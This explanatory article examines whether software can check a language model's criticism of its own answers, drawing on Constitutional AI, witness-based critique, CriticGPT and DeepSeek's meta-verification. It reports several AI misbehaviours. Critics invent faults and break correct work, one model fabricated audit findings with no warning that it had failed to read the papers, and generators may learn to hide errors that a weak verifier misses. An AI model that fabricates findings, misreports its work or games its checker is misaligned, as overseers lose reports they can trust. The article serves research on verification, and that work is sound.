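# Whether a Program Can Check an AI's Criticism of Its Own Work

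## What a self-critique claims and what it means to check it

A self-critique is a language model's written criticism of its own answer. Developers use it to guide a rewrite of the answer, or to make training data so that later versions of the model do better on the first attempt. Both uses depend on the criticism being right, and often it isn't. A model can report a fault that doesn't exist, apply a rule to a case the rule doesn't cover, or focus on a minor flaw and miss the real mistake. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test the criticism with software before it is used.

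The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the critic is the model that writes the critique. In self-critique, they are the same model. The checker is whatever then tests the critique. It can be ordinary code, a proof assistant (a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step), another model, or a person.

### The critique-and-revise loop

The best-known use of self-critique is in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful replies. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify ways in which its reply was harmful, unethical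 or illegal, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. When they asked it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking.

Each of the 16 pairs of instructions expressed a principle, a written standard that a criticism can appeal to. Together, the principles formed the "constitution" of the paper's title. The researchers ran the loop four times on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a new model on the revised replies. In a second stage, a model used a principle to choose the better of two replies, and these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens behaviour that scores well.

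Nothing in this pipeline tested the critiques. When Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, they found that it "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". One of their printed examples begins with a question about shoplifting. By the third revision, the reply states that theft is illegal and unethical and suggests food banks. The fourth critique objects that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children. No child appears in the conversation, but the fourth revision drops the statement that theft is illegal.

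The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. Most of that improvement likely came from the instruction to remove harmful content, since large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly.

A later version of the loop is still in use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which Claude reviews a conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution and rewrites the reply. They then tested the trained models in fictional scenarios that offer a chance to blackmail someone or sabotage research. Leaving out the review-and-rewrite step raised the rate of misbehaviour to 19%, about 19 times the rate with the step included. This result measures how the trained models behaved, not how often the reviews were right about the replies.

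### What a wrong critique costs

*Constitutional AI* started from mostly bad replies, so even a poor critique could do little harm. It can do more when the first answer is usually right. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) had five models answer college-level materials science questions, look for problems in their answers, and revise. The revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the model reported a problem that was not there. The net loss was largest on easy questions, where the models' first answers were most often right. These were older models without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

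The same kind of damage also appeared in a 2026 experiment across six kinds of task, cited in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). AI agents were told that work already verified as correct was faulty, and they then damaged it.

When a critique is used to compute a reward, an error in it can affect more than one answer, because training teaches the generator to satisfy the critic even where the critic is wrong. Bai and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a model for too long on AI feedback, which in their case was comparisons rather than critiques. The model became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts and padded its replies with stock reassurance.

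Claims made in a critique can also end up in later work. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a system in which several models search for mathematical proofs and save useful statements to a shared library. The system screened the proofs but had no equivalent screen for reviews of them, and 24 of the 93 statements added during the runs came from reviews. A reviewer might derive "p = 3/7" from an assumption it made only to refute. The library would keep the equation without the refutation, and a later model could then build on it.

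### One critique, five objections

Suppose someone asks a model whether a drug works. The model replies that a trial had 240 patients, that 60% improved, "so 160 improved", and that the drug therefore works. Asked to criticise this reply, it makes five objections, an objection being one separate claim of fault within a critique:

1. The reply states that 160 patients improved.
2. The right figure is 144.
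3. The trial had no control group.
4. The conclusion does not follow.
5. The reply breaches a principle against overstating evidence.

A text search settles objection 1. This objection is hardly a complaint on its own, but it is worth testing because critics can misquote, and objection 2 applies only if the reply gave the figure 160.

Checking Objection 2 requires calculating 0.60 × 240, which is 144. The result shows only that 240, 60% and 160 cannot all be right. If 160 patients did improve, the percentage is wrong and should be about 67%. In that case, the critic has found a real inconsistency but proposed the wrong correction. Deciding whether the count or the percentage is wrong requires the trial's own report.

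Checking objection 3 requires that report from the start, because the reply can't show how the trial was designed. It is usually harder to show that a document lacks something than that it contains it. A program could search the report for "placebo" or "control", but it could miss a control group described as a "comparison arm", and it would also match "uncontrolled".

Checking objection 4 requires judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Many patients recover without treatment, so a rate of improvement with nothing to compare it against is weak evidence that the drug caused the improvement. This objection depends heavily on objection 3. It hardly depends on objection 2, because the conclusion is equally weak with 144 patients or 160.

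To check objection 5, someone has to interpret a principle. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Such a text is prose, so careful readers applying it can disagree about whether the word "works" overstates the evidence.

An objection is valid if the alleged fault exists and breaches the cited standard. In the shoplifting example, the reply did discuss the law, as the critic complained, but the objection was invalid because no standard about speaking to young children applied.

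A checker that accepts an invalid objection makes a false acceptance, and the resulting revision may damage a good answer. If it rejects a valid objection, it makes a false rejection, which leaves a real fault in place. Critics can make the same two errors when judging answers, so it is easy to confuse a critic's error with a checker's. For example, a critic that condemns a right answer has made a false rejection, and a checker that then passes the objection has made a false acceptance.

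Any score for a critic or a checker has to count both kinds of error, rejecting what is right and passing what is wrong. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of the share of right answers that a critic passes and the share of wrong answers that it catches. A critic that approves everything scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so its combined score is 0.

Some researchers define a critique as valid if it passes a check. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) count a critique as valid when a verifier with a fixed budget accepts the evidence attached to it, and they require that the verifier never accept bad evidence. This rule is workable for a contest between models, but it assumes that the verifier meets that requirement. When a program does the checking, much of the doubt is about whether it will accept bad evidence.

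### Three questions that studies run together

Evaluating a critique can mean checking whether the answer is right, whether each objection is valid, or whether the critique found every fault. These checks can give different results. Even if a later controlled trial proves that the drug works, objection 4 would still be valid, because this trial did not show it. A critique that made only the first two objections could be accurate and still miss the main reason the reply misleads.

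Many studies measure only whether the answer is right, largely because answer keys are available and few comparable keys exist for checking objections. The accuracy figures in *MatSciBench* are an example. *Stepwise Think-Critique* also scores verdicts on individual reasoning steps. The answer key settles whether a verdict on the final answer is correct, but the step labels are only a proxy for whether each step is correct.

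In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) show how much a correct final answer can hide. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics problems and labelled the final answer separately from the first false step. In 130 solutions both the answer and the reasoning were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight models then looked for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it.

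The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions the models flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed. Their mean score rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when they had the correct answer. The share of flawed solutions in which they correctly identified the faulty step rose less, from 0.261 to 0.379. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a hidden error, there was no evidence that having the correct answer helped.

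A program can ignore the reasoning and flag a solution whenever its final answer differs from the key. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and never flags a sound one, so its balanced accuracy is (83/107 + 1)/2, or 0.888. None of the eight models scored that high without the key. Yet the program cannot locate any errors, and it passes the 24 flawed solutions whose final answers match the key.

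Yeadon and colleagues also took solutions they had labelled as sound and gave them to seven of the models, along with a false answer presented as correct. Flagging rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the model blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning.

This evidence is limited because the group has only 24 solutions, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. People also find the task hard. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact faulty step only 43% of the time.

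*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a much higher rate of bad reasoning behind right answers. A critic model rejected the reasoning behind 181 of 195 correct answers, and behind all 195 wrong answers in the comparison. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they examined, but only eight of those were rejections, which is too few to tell whether the critic was right nearly every time or was too strict.

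Some work does score the critique itself. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a critique into single claims and measures its precision (the share of its claims that are factual) and its recall (the share of points in a reference critique that it covers). If the five objections about the drug trial were the reference, a critique making only the first two would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/5. OpenAI's GPT-4 both wrote the reference critiques and judged the claims, so a critique would not lose recall for missing a fault that GPT-4 had also missed.

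Even perfect precision does not guarantee a successful critique. The rating guide in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) scores correctness separately from strength, because a critique can include a false claim and still defeat its target. If the critic of the drug reply had made an arithmetic error and written 134, its case against the conclusion would be just as strong. A checker that rejected the whole critique for that error would also discard objections 3 and 4, which is a good reason to check objections one at a time.

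### From fixed rules to a model's opinion

A programmatic check is one that software runs without a person. Such checks differ most importantly in whether the verdict comes from fixed rules or from a model that the software calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists string matching, software tests and static analysis (inspecting code without running it) among the fixed-rule checks. These are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle free-form text, but their verdicts can vary from run to run and need calibrating against human ones. For the drug reply, fixed rules can check objection 1 and the arithmetic in objection 2, while objections 4 and 5 need a model or a person.

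In checks between these ends, a model judges and code restricts what it may conclude. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) has a model test reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers. To reject a criticism as refuted, the model must supply a passage of at least eight words copied exactly from the paper. Code then searches the paper for that passage and downgrades the verdict if it isn't there. To uphold a complaint that something is missing, the model must list at least three terms it searched for. The same procedure would suit objection 3, but it needs the version of the document that was criticized. The researchers had the final papers, which authors may have amended after the review, and they note that this can inflate the number of refuted criticisms.

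*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement. A model judges whether a set of passages supports a claim, and the program then applies four rules to the verdict. One rule rejects a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" unless the model marked at least one passage as pointing that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. The model assigns that confidence itself, so the rule catches a verdict that conflicts with the model's stated reasons but not a passage that the model misread. Looking up a quotation is a firmer test because it compares the model's output with text the model did not write, although a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant.

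Proposals for checking self-critiques fall at different points on this range. One is to accept an objection only if it comes with a witness, which is evidence, such as a counterexample or failing test, that a program can check without judging the whole answer. Another is to train a second model in meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a critic reports exist and justify its verdict. A third is to translate the reasoning into a formal language so that a proof assistant can check each step.

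Others hold that people must make the final decision, no matter what the software can do. Bai and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it entirely. Marro and colleagues give people the final decision, but only on narrow claims, such as whether a counterexample refutes a particular step. People see a claim only when a panel of judge models fails to agree on it, so they never see an error that the whole panel shares.

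## The case for accepting only criticisms backed by evidence a program can test

The simplest protection against bad criticism is to ignore every objection that comes without a witness, meaning evidence a program can test. Suppose a model has to colour a network of forty points so that no two linked points share a colour, and a critic objects that points 1 and 3 are linked and both red. A program can look up the two colours and search the list of links. If both claims are true, the colouring is wrong, and the program has shown this without knowing how to colour a network or reading the other 38 colours. If either is false, the program rejects the objection.

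This rule puts the burden of proof on the critic. Models can easily produce objections, while a person can spend an hour weighing one that turns out to be baseless. The rule also protects good answers from imaginary problems, which caused most of the damage to right answers in the materials science experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If the check never accepts bad evidence, an imaginary problem can't trigger a revision, and training can't reward the generator for fixing one. The drawback is that a flawed answer stays unchanged when nobody can demonstrate what is wrong with it.

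### What a witness proves

Marro and colleagues define a critique as a claim of error together with a witness that lets a verifier evaluate the claim. They write the check as a function:

Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved

Here w is the witness, q the question, a the answer, and B the budget of effort the verifier may spend. "Unresolved" means the verifier could not decide within the budget; without this third outcome, it would have to guess. In the contest between models, unresolved disputes are not scored. In a revision loop, the strict rule implies that an unresolved objection changes nothing.

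There are three types of claim. An incorrectness claim is that the answer contains a specific error, and its witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer. An ill-posedness claim is that the question is defective, for instance because it has two readings that lead to different answers. An obscurity claim is that nobody can check the answer within the budget, because it skips a major step or never defines a symbol.

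An upheld obscurity claim proves less than an upheld incorrectness claim, since the missing step may well be true. Marro and colleagues count both as a loss for the model that answered. That is reasonable when ranking models, but a model revising its answer should correct an incorrect step and may only need to explain an obscure one.

The rule suits only some subjects. Marro and colleagues call a domain witness-admitting if wrong answers in it have witnesses that a verifier can check from a short excerpt. Much of mathematics and programming qualifies, but matters of taste and some claims that a thing exists do not. If an AI claims that some number has a certain property without giving the number, a critic cannot refute the claim with one counterexample, because another number might have the property.

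For the drug-trial reply, a strict filter would keep the objection about the arithmetic but discard the more important objection, that the conclusion does not follow, because that objection has no evidence a program can test.

Even where witnesses exist, checking them cannot prove an answer correct. If the verifier is sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness, an upheld incorrectness claim proves the answer wrong. But if no critic produces a witness, that shows only that these critics found no error this verifier could confirm within the budget. Marro and colleagues therefore call such an answer "critique-resilient" instead of correct. They also warn that a model could learn to make errors that a limited verifier cannot detect, which is a particular worry if the check helps determine the model's reward.

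Marro and colleagues estimated how many errors go undetected by looking for surviving answers to the same question that contradict each other. At least one answer in each such pair must be wrong, and no critic exposed the error. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, compared 3,779 pairs and judged 160 of them (4.2%) incompatible. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from the old GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. They take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two strong models can give the same wrong answer without contradicting each other.

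### Eight models judging one another

The main experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Each wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to solve it. A question counted only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. That left 1,897 attempts. The answering model gave up in 78. The question's author accepted 1,201 of the other 1,819 answers and objected to 618.

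After a short debate between the two models, the six uninvolved models voted on the objection, and a unanimous vote was final. They unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10. Another 44, only about 7%, went to people with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science to decide. (These counts add up to 620, two more than the number of objections.)

The method therefore seems to take little effort, but the judges were models, not fixed rules, and all six could still uphold a bad witness. The experiment also gave them little chance to go wrong. Only 10 of the 576 unanimous verdicts were rejections, so a judge that upheld everything would have matched 98% of them. Rejections were probably rare partly because each critic had up to five rounds to check and revise its critique before submitting it.

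The contested cases were more mixed. Judging by the final win totals, people upheld about 27 of them and rejected about 15. Disagreement among the judges was therefore a useful sign that an objection might be invalid.

Marro and colleagues also report that each model's verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's between 88% and 96% of the time, even for GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly. The accompanying scores imply that nearly all of this agreement concerned genuine errors, so it is little evidence of how the models handle false objections, which a checker is meant to catch.

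Two of their scoring rules matter for anyone reusing the scheme. An objection to a wrong answer counts as rejected if the critic has misdiagnosed the error, which is right if the aim is to test objections rather than answers. If a critique makes one true claim and one false one, the whole critique counts as upheld. A revision based on it would act on the false claim too, which is another reason to check objections one at a time.

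### An exact checker for GPT-4, and what has changed since

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared self-critique with checking by ordinary code. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 on tasks that code can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring is the network puzzle described above. In Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of actions and properties disguised.

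In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 wrote an answer, criticised it and tried again until it approved its answer or reached 15 rounds. In the other conditions, a program judged the answer. For the two planning tasks, that program was VAL, which runs through a plan and checks each move against the rules. For each task, the table gives the share of 100 problems solved.

| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Code names the first error | Code only accepts or rejects, 25 fresh tries |
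|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-critique made three of the four results worse, and false rejections explain much of the decline. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, so it kept replacing correct answers with worse ones. Its criticisms of colourings often cited links that were not in the network, and a program with the list of links would have refuted every such criticism.

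These results are often cited as support for external checking, and rightly so. They support the witness rule less directly, because the code tested whole answers and not GPT-4's objections. When a program can test whole answers, a critic doesn't need to supply a witness. The last column shows this, since on three of the four tasks, fresh attempts without any criticism did better than attempts guided by a correct description of the first error.

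An accurate objection can clearly help a good deal, at least on some tasks. In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems within 15 rounds when the code reported only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when the code identified the first bad move. These results seem to contradict their conclusion that the content of the feedback hardly matters.

The finding that self-critique fails on planning has not held up for later models. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% without self-critique to 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five critiques of each plan. With VAL in place of the critic, it reached 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 89.5% with one critique per plan. Both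 models date from 2024, and the comparison with GPT-4 is loose because Gemini saw 16 example plans and worked in a formal planning language.

Most of the improvement came from the instructions to the critic. For each move, the model had to look up the conditions, say whether they held, and write out the resulting position. This raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5% on a harder set with three to seven blocks. When the researchers instead asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning it through, accuracy reached only 57.5%. So the critic did well when it imitated VAL, which also produced a record that VAL could have checked line by line.

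A gap remained on the harder set, where accuracy reached 92.7% with VAL's feedback. The critic's typical mistake had also reversed. It now rarely rejected correct plans and mostly erred by approving bad ones. A filter on objections cannot catch these errors, because the critic raises no objection to test.

Models have since become strong planners without any critique. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. It solved 245, while the best conventional planner they tried solved 234. They still used VAL to check every plan, because a language model, unlike a conventional planner, does not guarantee that its plans are valid.

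### Refuting an invented fault by text search

Exact checkers like VAL exist for few tasks, but much cruder tools can refute some objections. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 150 academic papers, giving each a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "deteriorations" for "improvements") and an absurd phrase, often "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

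The model found 18 of 30 planted errors in small batches totalling ten papers, but only 4 of 144 in batches of eight, totalling 48 papers. It returned neat tables of findings with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons, with no warning that it had failed to process the documents. The absurd phrases it listed included "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which occur in none of the papers.

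A finding of this kind is a claim that a certain phrase occurs in a certain document, which a text search can settle with very little computation. The scoring program compared the findings with a list of the planted errors, and Parekh and colleagues recommend that any real auditing system search the source text before it accepts a finding. This is probably the strongest practical argument for witnesses. The fabricated tables looked just like the genuine ones, so a reader judging by presentation could not have told them apart, but a few lines of code would have removed every invented phrase.

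The collapse may have happened simply because the model failed to open the papers, which the researchers supplied as web links. They also tested only one model, once. The text search is still just as useful, because it works whatever caused the fabrication.

The same study shows the limits of text search. In one paper, the researchers planted the phrase "volcano dance", and the model reported "disco dance" at the right place. An exact search would reject that criticism even though the fault is real. In another trial, the model reported six errors in a single paper, none of which the researchers had planted. They could not tell whether the model had invented these errors or found them in the original paper. A search can confirm that the reported wording appears in the paper, but not whether it is wrong. Parekh and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers judged most such unplanted findings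 to be genuine.

### From CriticGPT to a reviewer that runs the code

The rule should suit programming well, because a critic can often demonstrate a bug by running code. The first large effort to train a critic for code relied on human ratings instead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on short pieces of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then rated critiques of it, so they knew of at least one real bug to look for. OpenAI trained a model to predict these ratings and rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that the model scored highly.

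CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones.

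McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off but not remove it. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of a predicted quality score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques but also more false claims. Human help was more effective. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments, often by deleting some, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and passed on fewer invented ones. In effect, they did the filtering that the witness rule would assign to a program.

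OpenAI's later code reviewer came closer to gathering evidence. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so much of its work is self-critique. Earlier systems mostly received only the changed lines. When the researchers gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

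A reviewer that can run code is still not obliged to submit a failing test with each comment. Trębacz and colleagues decide what is worth reporting by expected value instead. They want comments that maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making only if its probability of being correct exceeds (V + F)/(S + F), where S is the time saved by catching the bug, V is the time spent checking the comment, and F is the additional time a false alarm wastes. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes 20 more, and the developer would lose 15 minutes if the bug went through. The threshold is 30/35, or 86%. If the comment includes a witness, such as a failing test that the developer can assess in 2 minutes, the threshold falls to 22/35, or 63%. For a bug that would waste ten hours, the threshold is about 5%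 even without a test. On this reasoning, it would be a mistake to suppress a plausible warning about a serious flaw just because the reviewer could not demonstrate it.

Requiring testable evidence for every criticism also suits some training poorly. Trębacz and colleagues want automated checks during training to catch as many errors as possible, so they accept more false alarms there than in a tool for developers. They acknowledge that the generator may learn to write overly cautious code to satisfy an over-sensitive checker. For that reason, they treat reviewing code for developers as a separate training task.

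At OpenAI, authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for human-written changes and 46% for changes that Codex had written entirely. These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they do not measure how many were valid. An author may make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing, and Codex often makes the edit for them. An author may also ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor or belongs in another change. The share of valid comments could therefore be higher or lower than 52.7%. A test that fails before the edit and passes after it would be better evidence, because it would at least show that the edit changed the behaviour in dispute.

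### When the evidence tests the wrong thing

Even a failing test proves only that the code and the test are inconsistent. Suppose a task asks for the median of a list, and the critic writes a test that expects 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The function returns 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers, which is the usual definition. The test fails every time anyone runs it, even though the function is right. If the generator changes the function to pass the test, it breaks correct code, which requiring a test was supposed to prevent.

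The network puzzle avoids this problem because the task supplies the list of links, but in the median example the critic supplied the expected value. This is more dangerous in self-critique, because a model that misreads a task when writing the code may misread it the same way when writing the test, and then the test passes. Marro and colleagues note a similar weakness in formal verification, where a proof assistant can confirm that a solution meets its specification even when the specification is wrong. A witness for code must therefore include the source of the expected value, such as a sentence in the task, and someone or something has to confirm that the sentence means what the critic says it means.

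Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, ran into this problem with physics simulations. In their system, a language model turns a written request into input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground storage of carbon dioxide. Fixed rules then check the files and the results. One request called for injecting 2 kg of gas per second for 1,460 days and then stopping. The model wrote files that set the rate at 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. A rule compared the gas stored with the gas injected, found that they matched, and passed the simulation. The rule correctly confirmed that the simulation conserved mass, but it didn't test whether the simulation followed the request.

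The researchers also tried a critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that read the input files before the simulation ran. They prepared 12 pairs of files, each with one valid file and one with a deliberate defect. Each defect contradicted an explicit requirement in the request, but none of the fixed rules covered that requirement, so all 24 files passed the existing checks. The critic identified the contradiction in all 12 defective files.

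It nevertheless failed the test the researchers had set in advance, which required it to catch at least 10 of the 12 defects and to approve at least 11 of the 12 valid files without edits or human review. It approved one of the valid files and sent the other 11, unchanged, to a person. The researchers had also ruled out any edit beyond the defect itself, but the fixed rules let through one of the critic's corrections that changed an unrelated output setting. Taverniers and colleagues left the critic out of their main results.

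Twelve pairs is a small sample, but a false-alarm rate near 11 in 12 would make the critic useless as a gate. If 10 of 100 files were defective, it would flag all 10 and about 82 of the 90 good ones. It looks much better as a source of objections, because it named the right contradiction every time, which a critic that flagged files indiscriminately could not have done.

A strict filter that relied on the existing rules would have rejected all 12 valid objections in this case, because none of those rules covered the requirements in question. A better filter would require the critic to quote both the requirement in the request and the conflicting line in the file. Code could then confirm that both quotations exist, convert the units and compare the values. That should remove an objection to a file whose value matches the request, but it would still take judgement to decide whether the two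 passages refer to the same quantity. For example, one might give a rate for the whole site and the other a rate for each well.

To address the injection error, Taverniers and colleagues added fixed rules that compared the rate and duration in the file with those in the request. They also added code that built the injection schedule directly from the requested values. Five further runs, each starting from the written request, all followed the schedule. The general checks had missed the original error, but once people understood it, they could write a rule to catch it if it happened again.

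## The case for training a second model to check the criticism

The fixed rules in the carbon-storage simulations caught only the kinds of error that somebody had foreseen, and many good criticisms fit no rule. For example, the objection "Step 5 assumes what the proof is meant to establish" may be fatal to a mathematical proof, but a program can't check it by running code or looking something up. A mathematician would read the proof and decide whether the objection holds. Some researchers have trained a model to do the same.

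Such a checker will make mistakes, but it can still be useful. In a made-up example, a critic raises 100 objections, 70 of them real, and the checker confirms 90% of the real ones and 20% of the invented ones. That leaves 63 real objections and 6 invented ones, so the critic's precision (the share of its objections that are real) rises from 70% to about 91%. However, the checker also wrongly dismisses 7 real faults.

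In general, if the checker confirms a share c of the real objections and a share f of the invented ones, it multiplies the odds that a confirmed objection is real by c/f. Here c/f is 4.5, so the odds rise from 7:3 to 10.5:1. The same checker helps much less when the critic is usually wrong. If only 10 of the 100 objections are real, the checker confirms 9 real and 18 invented ones, so two thirds of the remaining criticism is still false. This is likely to happen when the generator is strong and the critic always finds something to complain about.

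The check also cannot recover faults that the critic missed. If the answers contained 100 faults, only 63 are left to guide a revision.

### A loophole in rewarding the verdict

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The team wanted a model to write better mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key, so the team trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to read a proof, list its faults and score it.

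They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The critic's reward during training was:

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The critic's score is s′ and the expert's is s. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert marked 0 gets half the reward.

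This reward doesn't depend on the faults the critic lists. Suppose the expert gave a proof 0 because its third step is circular. A critic that also gives 0, but complains of a division by zero that never occurs, earns full reward. A generator that revises its proof on this advice will try to fix the division and leave the circular step in place. *Stepwise Think-Critique* has a similar gap. It rewards a self-critique when the verdict on the final answer matches the answer key, so the judgements of earlier steps can improve only indirectly.

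Models from 2026 still often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, in which experts had recorded the errors. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts' record. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points. Some of that drop may be unfair, since a model would lose credit for finding a real error that the experts had missed.

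### Scoring the objections themselves

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification. Mathematicians read samples of the critic's analyses and scored them for whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. The critic's reward then became:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct verdict can't make up for invented faults. The critic that reported the nonexistent division by zero now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

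The meta-verifier scores an analysis 0 if all the alleged faults are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all are valid, it scores the analysis 1, or 0.5 if the analysis contains misstatements or gives the proof a score that doesn't fit the faults. A critic therefore can't earn full marks by naming one trivial slip and rejecting the whole proof.

The meta-verifier checks only for false alarms, so it counts an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable even if the proof is obviously wrong. When an expert has scored the proof, R_score discourages this omission, because a critic that gives 1 to a worthless proof earns 0. But R_score gives the critic little reason to be thorough. If a proof has two fatal errors, the critic earns the full reward by raising one valid objection and giving a score of 0, so it gains nothing by finding the other error.

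### Rewarding the generator for admitting faults

Shao and colleagues also found that a generator asked to prove a theorem and assess its own proof in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the generator's reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score × R_meta

R_Y is the critic's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the generator's score for its own proof matches the critic's and the meta-verifier gives the accompanying analysis a high score. The table shows the reward for several cases, assuming the right format and full marks from the meta-verifier.

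| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator with a bad proof gets a higher reward for admitting the error than for claiming the proof is correct, and a higher one still for fixing it. The second row also covers a wrong proof that the critic mistakenly approves. This is a weakness, because accurately admitting the error then lowers the generator's reward by 0.24.

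Suppose a proof is wrong, and the critic gives it a score of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Claiming success then earns an average reward of q, while admitting the fault earns 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q), which is higher only when q is below one half. The reward therefore encourages honesty about faults the critic usually catches and discourages it about faults the critic usually misses.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

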